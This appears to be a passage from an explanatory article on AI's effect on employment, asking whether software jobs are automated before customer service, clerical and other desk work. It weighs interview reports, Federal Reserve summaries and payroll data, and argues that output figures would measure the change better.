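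Nine of the companies cut outsourced work in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews. AI replaced outsourcing in these cases, so outsourcing can't explain the change. Faisal adds that contractors, especially those abroad, are affected first. US employment statistics don't count foreign contractors, so they could miss some of the earliest job losses in software and customer service.

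In November 2025, a Federal Reserve summary of business conditions reported that "a few firms" had replaced entry-level positions with AI or needed fewer new hires because existing staff got more done, according to S&P Global (2025). Anthropic has also hired a smaller share of juniors. Neither account shows how many people the companies would have hired without AI, which managers can only guess.

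Huxiu reports that 55% of the AI uses with a clear benefit raised a company's output, while 19% cut its costs. If companies mostly use AI to produce more, hiring may slow without employment falling much. A shrinking business would find it harder to use AI to expand output, so layoffs could become more common in a recession even if AI stopped improving.

### What job counts can show about the order

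Employment data show how many jobs each occupation has gained or lost, but ranking occupations by automation also requires knowing how demand for each one's work responded to it.

Even the simpler ranking is hard to establish from existing studies. The payroll study divides occupations into five broad groups, and programmers and receptionists can fall into the same one. The Federal Reserve study follows coders closely but has no similar estimate for other exposed occupations. Household surveys cover everyone but include too few young workers in any one occupation to track them from month to month. Older workers in exposed jobs have mostly kept them, so the clearest changes are among people aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

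Within those limits, the data give some support to the idea that exposed desk jobs are changing before physical ones, at least for young workers. They don't show that software is changing before customer service, accounting or clerical work. The result is nearly identical when computer occupations are excluded, which is evidence against software having a large lead in lost junior jobs.

Output figures would help more than another employment series. If an occupation's output rises 30% while its employment falls 5%, output per worker rises about 37%, regardless of demand. A support centre could count the cases it resolves, if it also checks whether customers come back with the same problem. Software has no equally good measure of output, because extra code and even extra apps may go unused.
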